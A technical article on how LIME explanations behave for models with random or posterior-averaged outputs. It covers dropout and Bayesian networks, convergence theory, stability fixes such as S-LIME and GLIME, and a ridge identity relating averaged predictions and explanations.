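# LIME explanations of models with random or posterior-averaged outputs: faithfulness and stability

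## How does LIME work, and what makes a model's output random?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a small linear model to the outputs, and presents its coefficients as the explanation. If the model predicts flu, for example, the explanation might show that "sneeze" and "headache" raised the score and "no fatigue" lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025.

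LIME treats the model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input. A textbook chapter, SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Sampling*, presents this as an advantage, since the user can collect any number of "non-stochastic observations" from the model. But many models have random outputs. For example, a neural network may contain dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. If the user leaves dropout on at prediction time to see how uncertain the network is, each run of the network gives a slightly different output, and each run of LIME gives a different explanation. The natural fix is to run the network many times on every altered input and pass LIME the average. This makes the explanations more stable, but it is much less clear what they then describe or whether they are more correct.

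This happens in deployed software. DHIS2's *explain-lime Command Reference*, the manual for a tool that explains disease forecasts, warns that two identical commands can return different coefficients when the forecasting model is random. Setting the seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only LIME's choice of altered inputs, not the model's own randomness. CoreWeave's *Why does Explain prediction return different results?* describes the same problem with Shapley values, another explanation method, and suggests lowering the dropout rate.

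### LIME step by step

LIME first describes the input using features a person can understand. These are words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image, and columns in a table. LIME represents the original input $x$ as a string of ones, $x'$, with one entry per feature. A zero means that LIME has removed the feature by deleting the word, greying out the patch, or replacing the value in the column. The binary string is used only for the explanation, and the model itself may use a different representation, such as word embeddings.

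Next come the altered copies, or perturbed inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues choose at random how many features to keep and then which ones. Each binary string $z_i'$ corresponds to a real input $z_i$, on which LIME runs the model to get $f(z_i)$. For a classifier this is usually the probability of the class that the user wants explained. Copies close to the original should count for more, so each one gets a proximity weight

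$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, for instance) and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.

LIME then fits the surrogate $g$, a linear model on the binary features. It looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

The first term is a weighted squared loss that grows as the surrogate's outputs differ from the model's, especially close to $x$. The second term, $\Omega$, penalizes complexity. In the original version it is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, which limits explanations to $K$ features. Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select $K$ features with the Lasso (a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero) and then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares. Other implementations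 use ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients without removing any. Ridge is the default in the DHIS2 tool, and *GLIME*, a paper on a more stable variant of LIME, starts from the ridge version.

LIME's loss uses exactly one number, $f(z_i)$, for each perturbed input. If the model is random, that number is the output of a single run.

Suppose a classifier gives the two-word review "clever, funny" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting words produces only four possible inputs, including the original, so LIME can query them all. Suppose also that an input's weight halves with each deleted word.

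| Words kept | Model output | Weight | Surrogate output |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever, funny | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| clever | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| funny | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| neither | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Weighted least squares with an intercept and no penalty gives $g = 0.10 + 0.54\cdot\text{clever} + 0.24\cdot\text{funny}$. The explanation is the pair of word coefficients. Both words raise the prediction, and "clever" raises it about twice as much as "funny". The largest error is on the empty review, which has the smallest weight.

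Now suppose the classifier is random, and on a second run it returns 0.42 for "clever" alone, with the other three outputs unchanged. The coefficients become 0.48 for "clever" and 0.36 for "funny". If the output had been 0.24 instead, they would have been 0.42 and 0.48, making "funny" the more important word. LIME's choice of perturbed inputs doesn't cause this difference, because the four queries cover every possible perturbation. On real inputs, that choice is a second source of variation, even when the model is deterministic. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the uncertainties of LIME.

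### Where the randomness comes from

An ordinary neural network has fixed weights, so repeated forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) on the same input give the same prediction (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*). The output becomes random when something inside the network changes between runs.

With dropout, the random element is a set of masks that set some of the network's internal units to zero. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on afterwards and using the spread of the outputs to measure the network's uncertainty, which is called Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass draws new masks, and each set of masks defines a thinned network that is deterministic.

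Bayesian neural networks also produce random outputs, but on a more principled basis. Training one produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. This distribution, the posterior $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$, covers the settings that remain plausible given the data $\mathcal D$. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so practitioners fit a simpler distribution $q(w)$ to it. Bayes by Backprop, the algorithm of *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), learns such a distribution by gradient descent. It stores a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters, as Valdenegro-Toro explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). To make a prediction, the network runs with one set of weights sampled from $q(w)$, called a posterior draw. Like a dropout mask, each draw defines one deterministic function.

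Gal and Ghahramani's central claim is that dropout masks are draws from an approximation to the posterior of a particular probabilistic model. The quality of that approximation is open to doubt. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas users often fix the dropout rate without reference to the data. They find it more plausible to interpret dropout as averaging over many networks that share parameters. Even work that builds on the Bayesian interpretation, such as *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), distinguishes the dropout distribution from the exact Bayesian one. The dispute has limited importance for LIME because, whatever the draws represent, each one randomly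 selects one of many deterministic functions.

Language models are random for another reason. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the prompt, and the software usually draws one at random, appends it and repeats. The weights stay fixed and only the draw is random, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. LIME requires a number, so the user has to score the text first, for example 1 for "yes" and 0 for anything else. The average score over many runs estimates the probability that this one model produces "yes", without involving a posterior over weights.

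Deep ensembles are unusual because all their randomness occurs during training, before they make any predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several copies of a network, five by default, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the training examples. They average the copies' predictions with equal weight and present this as an alternative to Bayesian methods. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fits ensembles into the same scheme as Bayesian networks by treating training as the process that draws the weights, so that an ensemble is a finite set of draws, made once and kept. The average of five fixed networks is a deterministic function, so LIME can explain it without any noise from the model, although training another five networks would give a different function.

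### Averaging the draws

The Bayesian recipe for a prediction is to weigh every setting of the weights by its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. Nobody can compute the integral for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with the dropout distribution $q(w)$ and the integral with an average over $T$ stochastic forward passes:

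$$\bar f_T(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{w_t}(x),\qquad w_t\sim q(w).$$

Here $f_{w_t}(x)$ is the output of draw $t$, either a class probability or a predicted value. As $T$ grows, $\bar f_T(x)$ approaches the posterior mean prediction $\bar f(x)$, the average over all possible draws. If the posterior is approximate, $\bar f(x)$ is the mean under the approximation. For classifiers, the usual practice is to average the probabilities, not the raw scores that the network's last step converts into probabilities. That conversion is non-linear, so averaging the raw scores first would generally give a different function.

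To use LIME on the average, the user wraps the model:

```
function posterior_mean(z):
    total = 0
    repeat T times:
        w = draw_weights()        # or a new dropout mask
        total = total + model(z, w)
    return total / T

explanation = LIME(posterior_mean, x)
```

LIME receives only `posterior_mean`, not the individual draws or their spread. As written, the wrapper makes new draws for every perturbed input (fresh draws), but a user could instead make the $T$ draws once and reuse them for all perturbed inputs (shared draws).

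Systems unrelated to LIME use the same construction. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a design for clinical decision support, averages the dropout passes into one distribution, which its later stages use, including the one that decides when to abstain. A hundred passes is a common choice. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses a hundred in its benchmark, as does Peltola (2018), in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections*, when approximating a Bayesian image classifier. At the DHIS2 default of 300 perturbed inputs, a wrapper with $T=100$ needs 30,000 forward passes for one explanation. $\bar f_T$ is still random for any finite $T$, but with independent draws, averaging a hundred passes cuts the standard deviation to a tenth of that of a single pass.

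Turning dropout off also makes a dropout network's outputs repeatable, and it needs only one pass. Standard practice is then to scale the weights to compensate for the units that are no longer dropped. But this averages the weights, while the wrapper averages the outputs, and the two operations are not equivalent in a non-linear network. Gal and Ghahramani mention only an empirical argument that the results are close. Turning dropout off before running LIME therefore changes the function being explained, by an amount that may or may not be small.

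### Uncertain weights and noisy data

A model can be uncertain without its output being random. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's weights, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the observations, such as sensor noise, and more data of the same sort will not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings keep differing no matter how often one measures.

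In the regression models of Kendall and Gal, each draw outputs a predicted value $\hat y_t$ together with an estimate $\hat\sigma_t^2$ of the noise in the data. The total variance of the prediction is then approximately

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t \hat y_t^2-\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_t\hat y_t\Bigr)^2}_{\text{disagreement among draws}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{noise in the data}}.$$

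Only the first part makes $\hat y_t$ vary between runs. A classifier with fixed weights that has learned that some kind of image is equally likely to have either label outputs 0.5 on every pass, and LIME can explain it like any other deterministic model. A dropout network whose passes split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 also averages 0.5. A LIME user who sees only the wrapper's averaged output can't tell the two models apart at that input, even though only the dropout network's predictions vary between passes.

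Sampled text doesn't fit neatly under either heading. It varies because each output is drawn from the distribution defined by one set of weights, much as if the coin-toss classifier reported "heads" or "tails" instead of 0.5. Averaging over more passes brings the result closer to that model's own probability, but doesn't show what other plausible weights would have given.

### Faithfulness, local fidelity and stability

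An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how its target function behaves. A dropout network has several possible target functions: one particular draw, the posterior mean prediction, or the network with dropout off. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so we have to name the target.

Local fidelity is narrower. It measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on the perturbed inputs. Users often score it with R-squared, the share of the (weighted) variance that the surrogate reproduces, which is 0.98 in the toy review above. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" for the same idea, and they propose estimating faithfulness from the fit on the perturbed inputs. They also tested faithfulness without relying on the fit, by training classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, so that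 the important features were known in advance. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This test gives better evidence of faithfulness than R-squared, but it is available only for models simple enough to understand without LIME.

Stability is how little the explanation changes when LIME runs again on the same input and model. Knab and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover small changes in the input as well. They note that a user who gets an unstable explanation cannot tell which part of the process caused the instability. Randomness in the model's output adds another possible cause.

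Each property can hold without the other two, and toy cases are enough to show it.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise, and the proximity kernel is so wide that all four queries, one for each combination of the words, count equally. Least squares gives both words a coefficient of zero on every run, and R-squared is also zero. The explanation is badly wrong, because deleting either word from the original text changes the output from 0 to 1.

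If we drop the query with neither word from the random review classifier example, three queries remain to determine an intercept and two coefficients. The surrogate then fits every output exactly, so local fidelity, as measured by R-squared, is 1 whatever the model returned. Yet the coefficient of "funny" is 0.30 if the output for "clever" alone was 0.60, and 0.48 if it was 0.42. This is an extreme case of having too few queries for the number of coefficients, which is also a risk in practice. The DHIS2 tool typically has 40 to 50 features to fit, and its manual advises using several times as many perturbed inputs.

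A LIME explanation can be faithful without being stable. Suppose a model adds exactly 0.5 to its output for each of two words present, so that both together give 1. Independent coin flips decide which words stay in each perturbed input, and the explanation is limited to one word. Whichever word LIME selects will have a coefficient of about 0.5, which is accurate but incomplete. R-squared will be only about 0.5, because the other word accounts for the rest of the variation. Since the two words are equally important, random sampling determines which one the next run reports.

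## How faithful and stable is LIME when the model is deterministic?

Even when the model is deterministic, LIME's coefficients vary from run to run because it chooses the perturbed inputs at random. With more perturbed inputs, the coefficients vary less and settle towards fixed values. But those values may describe the model badly, in which case extra queries make the explanation more stable without making it more faithful.

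### The coefficients LIME converges to

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the fixed values for LIME's default treatment of tabular data. LIME first divides the range of each feature into $p$ bins that hold equal shares of the data. By default it uses four bins, split at the quartiles. To make a perturbed input, LIME picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from it. The binary feature $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ landed in the same bin as in the original input, and 0 otherwise. The perturbed input gets the weight $\pi=\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features that changed bin and $\nu$ is the bandwidth (the width of the proximity kernel).

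The theorem assumes that the model $f$ is bounded and that LIME fits the surrogate without a penalty. As the number of perturbed inputs grows, the coefficients then concentrate around an explicit vector $\beta$. For a table with $d$ features, its entries are

$$\beta_j=c^{-d}\left\{\frac{-pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]+\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb E[\pi z_j f(x)]\right\},\qquad c=\frac1p+\Bigl(1-\frac1p\Bigr)e^{-1/2\nu^2},$$

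where the expectations are averages over LIME's random perturbed inputs $x$. The default software does use a ridge penalty, but at its default of 5,000 perturbed inputs the penalty makes virtually no difference unless the bandwidth is small.

The theorem also gives a number of perturbed inputs that is enough for any chosen accuracy, but this number is too large to be useful in practice. With ten features, four bins, the default bandwidth and a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the formula requires more than $10^{20}$ perturbed inputs to guarantee coefficients within 0.1 of $\beta$ with 95% probability. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, a few thousand were enough for the average over repeated runs to match the theory closely.

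The formula becomes much simpler when the bandwidth is large, because all the weights approach 1:

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid b_j=b_j^\star]-\mathbb E[f(x)]\Bigr).$$

Here $b_j$ is the bin of feature $j$ in the perturbed input and $b_j^\star$ is its bin in the original. The bracket is the model's mean output when feature $j$ stays in its original bin, minus its overall mean output. Since all bins are equally likely, multiplying this difference by $p/(p-1)$ gives the mean output in the original bin minus the mean output in the other bins.

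Suppose a bank's model predicts an applicant's risk of defaulting on a loan. LIME divides income into four bins, and the model's mean output over all perturbed inputs is 0.30.

| Applicant's income bin | Mean predicted risk in that bin | Income coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.50 | 4/3 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.27 |
| Second quarter | 0.30 | 4/3 × (0.30 − 0.30) = 0 |
| Third quarter | 0.20 | 4/3 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.13 |
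| Highest quarter | 0.20 | 4/3 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.13 |

An applicant in the second quarter gets an income coefficient of zero, although moving to any other bin would change the average risk. An applicant in the highest quarter gets −0.13, although dropping to the third quarter would not change the average risk. The coefficient shows how the applicant's bin compares with the rest of the table, not how the model responds to small changes in this applicant's income, which many users would expect from a "local" explanation.

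### What the limit gets right

LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model never uses. This follows from the large-bandwidth formula because holding an unused feature in one bin doesn't change the mean output. Garreau and von Luxburg prove it for every bounded model and every bandwidth. They also ran LIME on a kernel regression model (which predicts from similarity to training examples) that ignored the last six columns of a wine dataset. The coefficients for those columns were zero apart from sampling noise.

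LIME also recovers linear models, up to a separate scaling factor for each feature. If the model multiplies feature $j$ by $\lambda_j$, the limiting coefficient is $\lambda_j$ times the difference between the feature's mean value in the original bin and its mean value in the other bins. The bandwidth does not affect this coefficient. A hundred runs of LIME on linear functions of 10 and 20 features matched these predictions. Because the scaling factor differs between features, the feature with the largest $\lambda_j$ may not have the largest LIME coefficient.

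Small changes to the model can't change the limit much either. With ten features, four bins and the default bandwidth, their bound implies that two models whose outputs never differ by more than 0.01 have coefficient vectors at most about 0.14 apart. The limit is also linear in the model, so the coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' coefficients.

### What the limit gets wrong

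The scaling factor for a linear model can be zero. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input falls in the third bin, and the other three means average −0.83, so the coefficient is $\lambda_j\times(2.5-(-0.83))=3.33\lambda_j$. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input falls in the middle bin, whose mean is zero, and the other four means also average zero, so the coefficient is zero however large $\lambda_j$ is. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features, where changing from four bins to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero.

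LIME's limiting coefficients are the same for any two inputs that fall in the same bin for every feature, even if the model's outputs for them are very different. The coefficients can also differ considerably between two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin boundary. The surrogate can't be accurate everywhere, because its output is the same for all inputs in the same set of bins, while the model's output generally varies among them.

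*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that, in a simplified version of LIME, the bandwidth can also give a zero coefficient to a feature the model uses. This version assumes Gaussian data, a linear model, and weights that depend on the actual distance between inputs instead of the number of changed bins. For the function $10x_1-10x_2$, with eight other features unused, the limiting coefficients at a bandwidth of 1 were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the function is equally sensitive to both features. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was zero while that of $x_1$ was not. The paper also proves that the surrogate's error at the explained input generally stays above a fixed positive amount, no matter how many perturbed inputs LIME uses.

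The default software can't lose a linear feature in this way, because its coefficients for linear models don't depend on the bandwidth. The bandwidth still affects explanations of non-linear models. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a kernel regression model of the wine data, a coefficient changed sign, so the same feature of the same input seemed to raise the prediction at one bandwidth and lower it at another. As the bandwidth approaches zero, all the coefficients shrink to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large bandwidth for this reason, and consider the default satisfactory.

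Decision trees produce a different kind of error, in which LIME can give a feature a nonzero coefficient even where the model is flat. A tree divides the input space into boxes and gives one output for each. Suppose two features have four bins each, and the model outputs 1 in one of the 16 cells and 0 in the rest. The columns of this grid are the bins of the first feature. The model is flat around an input in the same column as the special cell but at the far end of it. The mean output in that column is 1/4 and the overall mean is 1/16, so at a large bandwidth the coefficient of the first feature is 4/3 × (1/4 − 1/16) = 0.25. An input inside the special cell has the same coefficient for that feature.

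These artefacts arise because LIME measures distance by counting changed bins, so it treats cells that line up with the input as close even when they are far away. Garreau and von Luxburg found them in a tree fitted to a two-dimensional bump, and found similar ones in Gaussian kernel models. They expect the problem to be less visible with many features, because fewer cells line up by chance. With ten features, the single special cell in the example above would give coefficients of at most $1/4^9$, or about 0.000004.

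### Instability from sampling and feature selection

With a finite number of perturbed inputs, the coefficients scatter around their limits. The scatter shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of perturbed inputs, so halving it takes about four times as many queries. Even small errors can matter because LIME often reports only the top few features, and a small change in the coefficients can change which features make the list.

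The Lasso, the selection method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, is prone to this. It can be run step by step, each time adding the feature most correlated with the residual, which is the part of the model's output that the features chosen so far don't account for. If two features are almost equally correlated with the residual, which one enters first depends on the random sample, and that choice affects the later steps.

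Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested LIME on the function $x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$, with independent features and no noise. LIME should select the features in order of their coefficients. With 1,000 samples, it selected $x_3$ before $x_2$ in roughly 20% of runs.

They also measured the instability on a real dataset, the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 cases and 30 features. They trained a random forest of 500 trees, which classified about 95% of the test cases correctly, and ran LIME 100 times on one test case. Each run used 1,000 perturbed inputs and reported five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied between runs.

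Zhang and colleagues had earlier separated three sources of uncertainty: random sampling, the choice of settings such as neighbourhood size, and differences between inputs in how credible the model appears. They used a decision tree to divide synthetic data with eight features into six regions, and labelled the data in each region using a different linear rule with three active features. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region, selecting three features each time.

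The selected features varied between runs, but LIME also made a systematic error. In several regions, it mostly chose the features that divide the data into regions rather than those that matter within the region. Such an error is expected if coefficients compare an input with the whole dataset. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the perturbed inputs to a tenth of the default for a point in one region, LIME selected the three locally active features.

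To study differences between inputs, they used two classifiers of newsgroup posts with test accuracies of about 91% and 92%. One classifier separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. LIME consistently picked relevant words, such as "crypto", for one post but uninformative words for another. This is weaker evidence against LIME than the synthetic test, because the classifier may have relied on the uninformative words, in which case the explanation was faithful and the problem was in the model.

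Some explanations were stable. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs on each of two high-risk defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race, age and the number of prior offences. Zhang and colleagues call these explanations trustworthy. The agreement does rule out much sampling noise, but it doesn't rule out an error that would remain however many samples LIME drew, because that error would recur in every run.

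### Taking more samples, or sampling differently

The obvious cure for sampling noise is to use more perturbed inputs, but the number needed depends on the model and the input. Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to find it automatically. Whenever the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two best candidates and estimates the probability that a fresh sample would reverse their order. If this probability is below a chosen threshold $\alpha$, the feature enters. Otherwise, S-LIME calculates a larger sample size,

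$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2,$$

and starts again. Here $n$ is the current sample size, $p_n$ is the estimated probability of a reversal, and $Z_q$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. If 1,000 perturbed inputs leave a 20% chance of a reversal and the user accepts 5%, S-LIME needs about 3,800.

Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. On one breast cancer case, the average index for the top five features was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. LIME was less stable on that case than on most. Over 50 randomly chosen cases, the average rose only from 0.80 with LIME to 0.84 with S-LIME.

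S-LIME made a larger difference for a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records. Each patient had 25 measurements at 24 points in time, so LIME had 600 features to choose from. For two patients, LIME's index ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 and S-LIME's from 0.78 to 1, depending on how many of the top features were compared. However, the two methods could use different numbers of queries. LIME always used 1,000 perturbed inputs, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the breast cancer forest and 100,000 for the sepsis network.

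S-LIME needs a cap on the sample size because no number of samples can separate two equally important features, and without a cap it would keep drawing more. S-LIME doesn't change the explanation that LIME converges to as the sample grows. If the bins or the bandwidth favour the wrong features, S-LIME selects those features more reliably. Zhou and colleagues say that they address only sampling variance, not the user's settings or variability in the model.

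*GLIME* attributes much of the instability on images to the weights LIME gives perturbed images. LIME greys out each patch of an image with probability one half, so a typical perturbed image has lost half its patches. With 20 patches and the kernel width of 0.25 that the paper treats as the default, such an image has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even an image with one grey patch has a weight of only about $10^{-7}$, and only one perturbed image in 50,000 has that few grey patches. The weighted squared errors in LIME's loss therefore have almost no effect compared with the ridge penalty, which pulls every coefficient towards zero, and the order of the coefficients depends largely on which perturbed images happen to be sampled.

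These numbers depend heavily on the distance used. The paper's formula uses the Euclidean distance between the binary strings. With cosine distance and the same kernel width, an image that has lost half its patches would have a weight of about 0.25, and the penalty would be much less of a problem.

*GLIME* addresses this by building the weights into the sampling. Its binomial variant keeps each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and gives all perturbed images equal weight. It converges to the same coefficients as LIME but needs fewer queries. The paper bases the claim about queries on upper bounds for the number of perturbed images each method requires. Only LIME's bound contains the factor $2^{8d}$, where $d$ is the number of patches. Since both are only upper bounds, they don't establish how large the real difference is.

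The experiments used 100 ImageNet images and compared the top 20 patches across ten random seeds. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbed images, while the binomial variant was stable with 200 to 400. LIME's R-squared was close to zero at this width, which means the surrogate was nearly constant.

The stability at that width may mean little, because nearly every query would be the original image. By the paper's formula, the binomial variant greys out a patch with probability $1/(1+e^{16})$, or about one in nine million, so the expected number of grey patches in 2,000 images with 40 patches each is about 0.01. Repeated queries of the original image don't show which patches matter, so an explanation based on them can be perfectly stable and carry no information. At a kernel width of 1, the variant greys out about 27% of patches, and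 its advantage over LIME in the experiments is more meaningful.

Since the binomial variant has the same limit as LIME, it can't correct errors in that limit. Another variant in *GLIME* changes the limit by adding small Gaussian noise to the image instead of greying out patches. This keeps the perturbed images closer to the original and avoids the need to choose a replacement colour. But the explanation then describes how the model reacts to slight changes in a patch rather than to its removal.

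### Perturbed inputs that no one would write

Deleting words from a text often makes it ungrammatical. "The movie was bad" might become "movie bad", which is unlike the sentences the classifier was trained on. LIME fits its surrogate to the classifier's outputs on such fragments, but these outputs may be a poor guide to how the classifier handles normal text.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) choose which words to keep in each perturbed input and use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to replace the others so that the text remains fluent. Half of the replacements are supposed to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it. Each explanation uses 20 perturbed texts.

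They tested the method on classifiers built on BERT, an older, smaller kind of language model, for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), detecting toxic posts (HateXplain) and spotting unacceptable sentences (CoLA). Each task had 50 texts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Human annotators had marked the words in each text that justify its label. The score is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word gets a higher coefficient than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random coefficients would score 0.5.

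| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values, Integrated Gradients uses the model's internal gradients, and LLiMe has a language model paraphrase the whole text freely. LIME-LLM scored highest on all three tasks. On a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, Integrated Gradients was ahead for sentiment and toxicity.

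The size of the improvement over LIME is hard to interpret because LIME scores far below 0.5 on two tasks. If broken text only added noise to LIME's coefficients, the scores would move towards 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking of the words would give 0.664 for toxicity and 0.745 for acceptability, which is better than any method in the table. Something systematic must be pushing the marked words down the ranking, and it may have more to do with the signs of the coefficients than with fluency.

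The scores also measure agreement with people, not with the classifier. If a classifier reaches the right label by relying on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation should name that word, which would lower its score. The language model also influences the coefficients, because it fills the gaps with text meant to produce a given label. That text can vary between runs, which adds randomness that plain word deletion doesn't have.

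### Surrogates that can bend

Some of LIME's error comes from fitting a linear surrogate to a curved function. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replace the linear surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which join straight pieces at points chosen to fit the data. Each piece is a hinge function such as $\max(0, x-t)$, which is flat up to the value $t$ and rises linearly after that. They also draw perturbed inputs directly from a ball around the original input instead of sampling widely and weighting the results. They call the combination HF-LIME, for "high-fidelity".

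The experiments compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same ball but fits a linear surrogate. They covered five tabular datasets, three types of model (naive Bayes, random forests and neural networks) and six kernel widths, and measured each surrogate's root mean squared error on 50,000 new points from the ball. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's and 65% lower than LIME's. Much of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME comes from the sampling, since LEMON uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate. The test favours LEMON and HF-LIME because its points come from the same ball as their training data, while LIME is fitted to a wider area.

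The curved surrogate helps most when the neighbourhood is large enough for the model to be nonlinear within it. For the neural network on the wine data, the errors at a kernel width of 1 were 0.262 for LIME, 0.205 for LEMON and 0.106 for HF-LIME. At a width of 0.1, LEMON and HF-LIME had almost the same error (0.007 and 0.008) because the network is nearly linear on that scale.

A closer fit does not guarantee a better explanation, because the summary the user reads can misrepresent even an accurate surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues get one number per feature by treating the coefficient of each hinge function as its contribution and combining those that involve the same feature. Suppose the surrogate contains the term $3\max(0,x-5)$ and the input has $x=2$. This term is zero around $x=2$, so small changes in $x$ do not affect it, but its reported contribution is 3.

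Trees avoid this problem, because the user can follow an input's path and read it as a rule. But ordinary decision trees have abrupt splits and can change considerably with the sample. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed inputs, convert it into a small neural network with gradual splits, and adjust all the splits together to match the model. They report a consistently better fit than traditional LIME surrogates on several tabular datasets, but with more computation. Gradual splits also make the rules less exact, because an input near a threshold partly follows both branches.

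## Is explaining the average prediction the same as averaging the explanations?

For LIME in its plainest form, explaining the average prediction gives exactly the same result as averaging the draws' separate explanations. This holds for any number of draws and perturbed inputs, provided LIME uses the same perturbed inputs, proximity weights and ridge penalty for every draw and keeps all the features. Several common settings break this equality, including the default feature selection in the LIME library. Averaging a classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities can also change a coefficient's sign.

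### The ridge identity

Put the $N$ perturbed inputs in a matrix $Z$, one binary string per row, with an extra column of ones for the intercept. Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of proximity weights, $y$ the column of model outputs, and $\lambda$ the strength of the ridge penalty. LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$(y-Z\beta)^\top W(y-Z\beta)+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(Z^\top WZ+\lambda I)\beta=Z^\top Wy$, so the explanation is

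$$\hat\beta=Sy,\qquad S=(Z^\top WZ+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top W.$$

The matrix $S$ depends on the perturbed inputs, the weights and the penalty, but not on the model. The model affects the explanation only through $y$, which LIME multiplies by a fixed matrix. If $y_t$ holds the outputs of draw $t$, then

$$S\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}y_t\Bigr)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}Sy_t.$$

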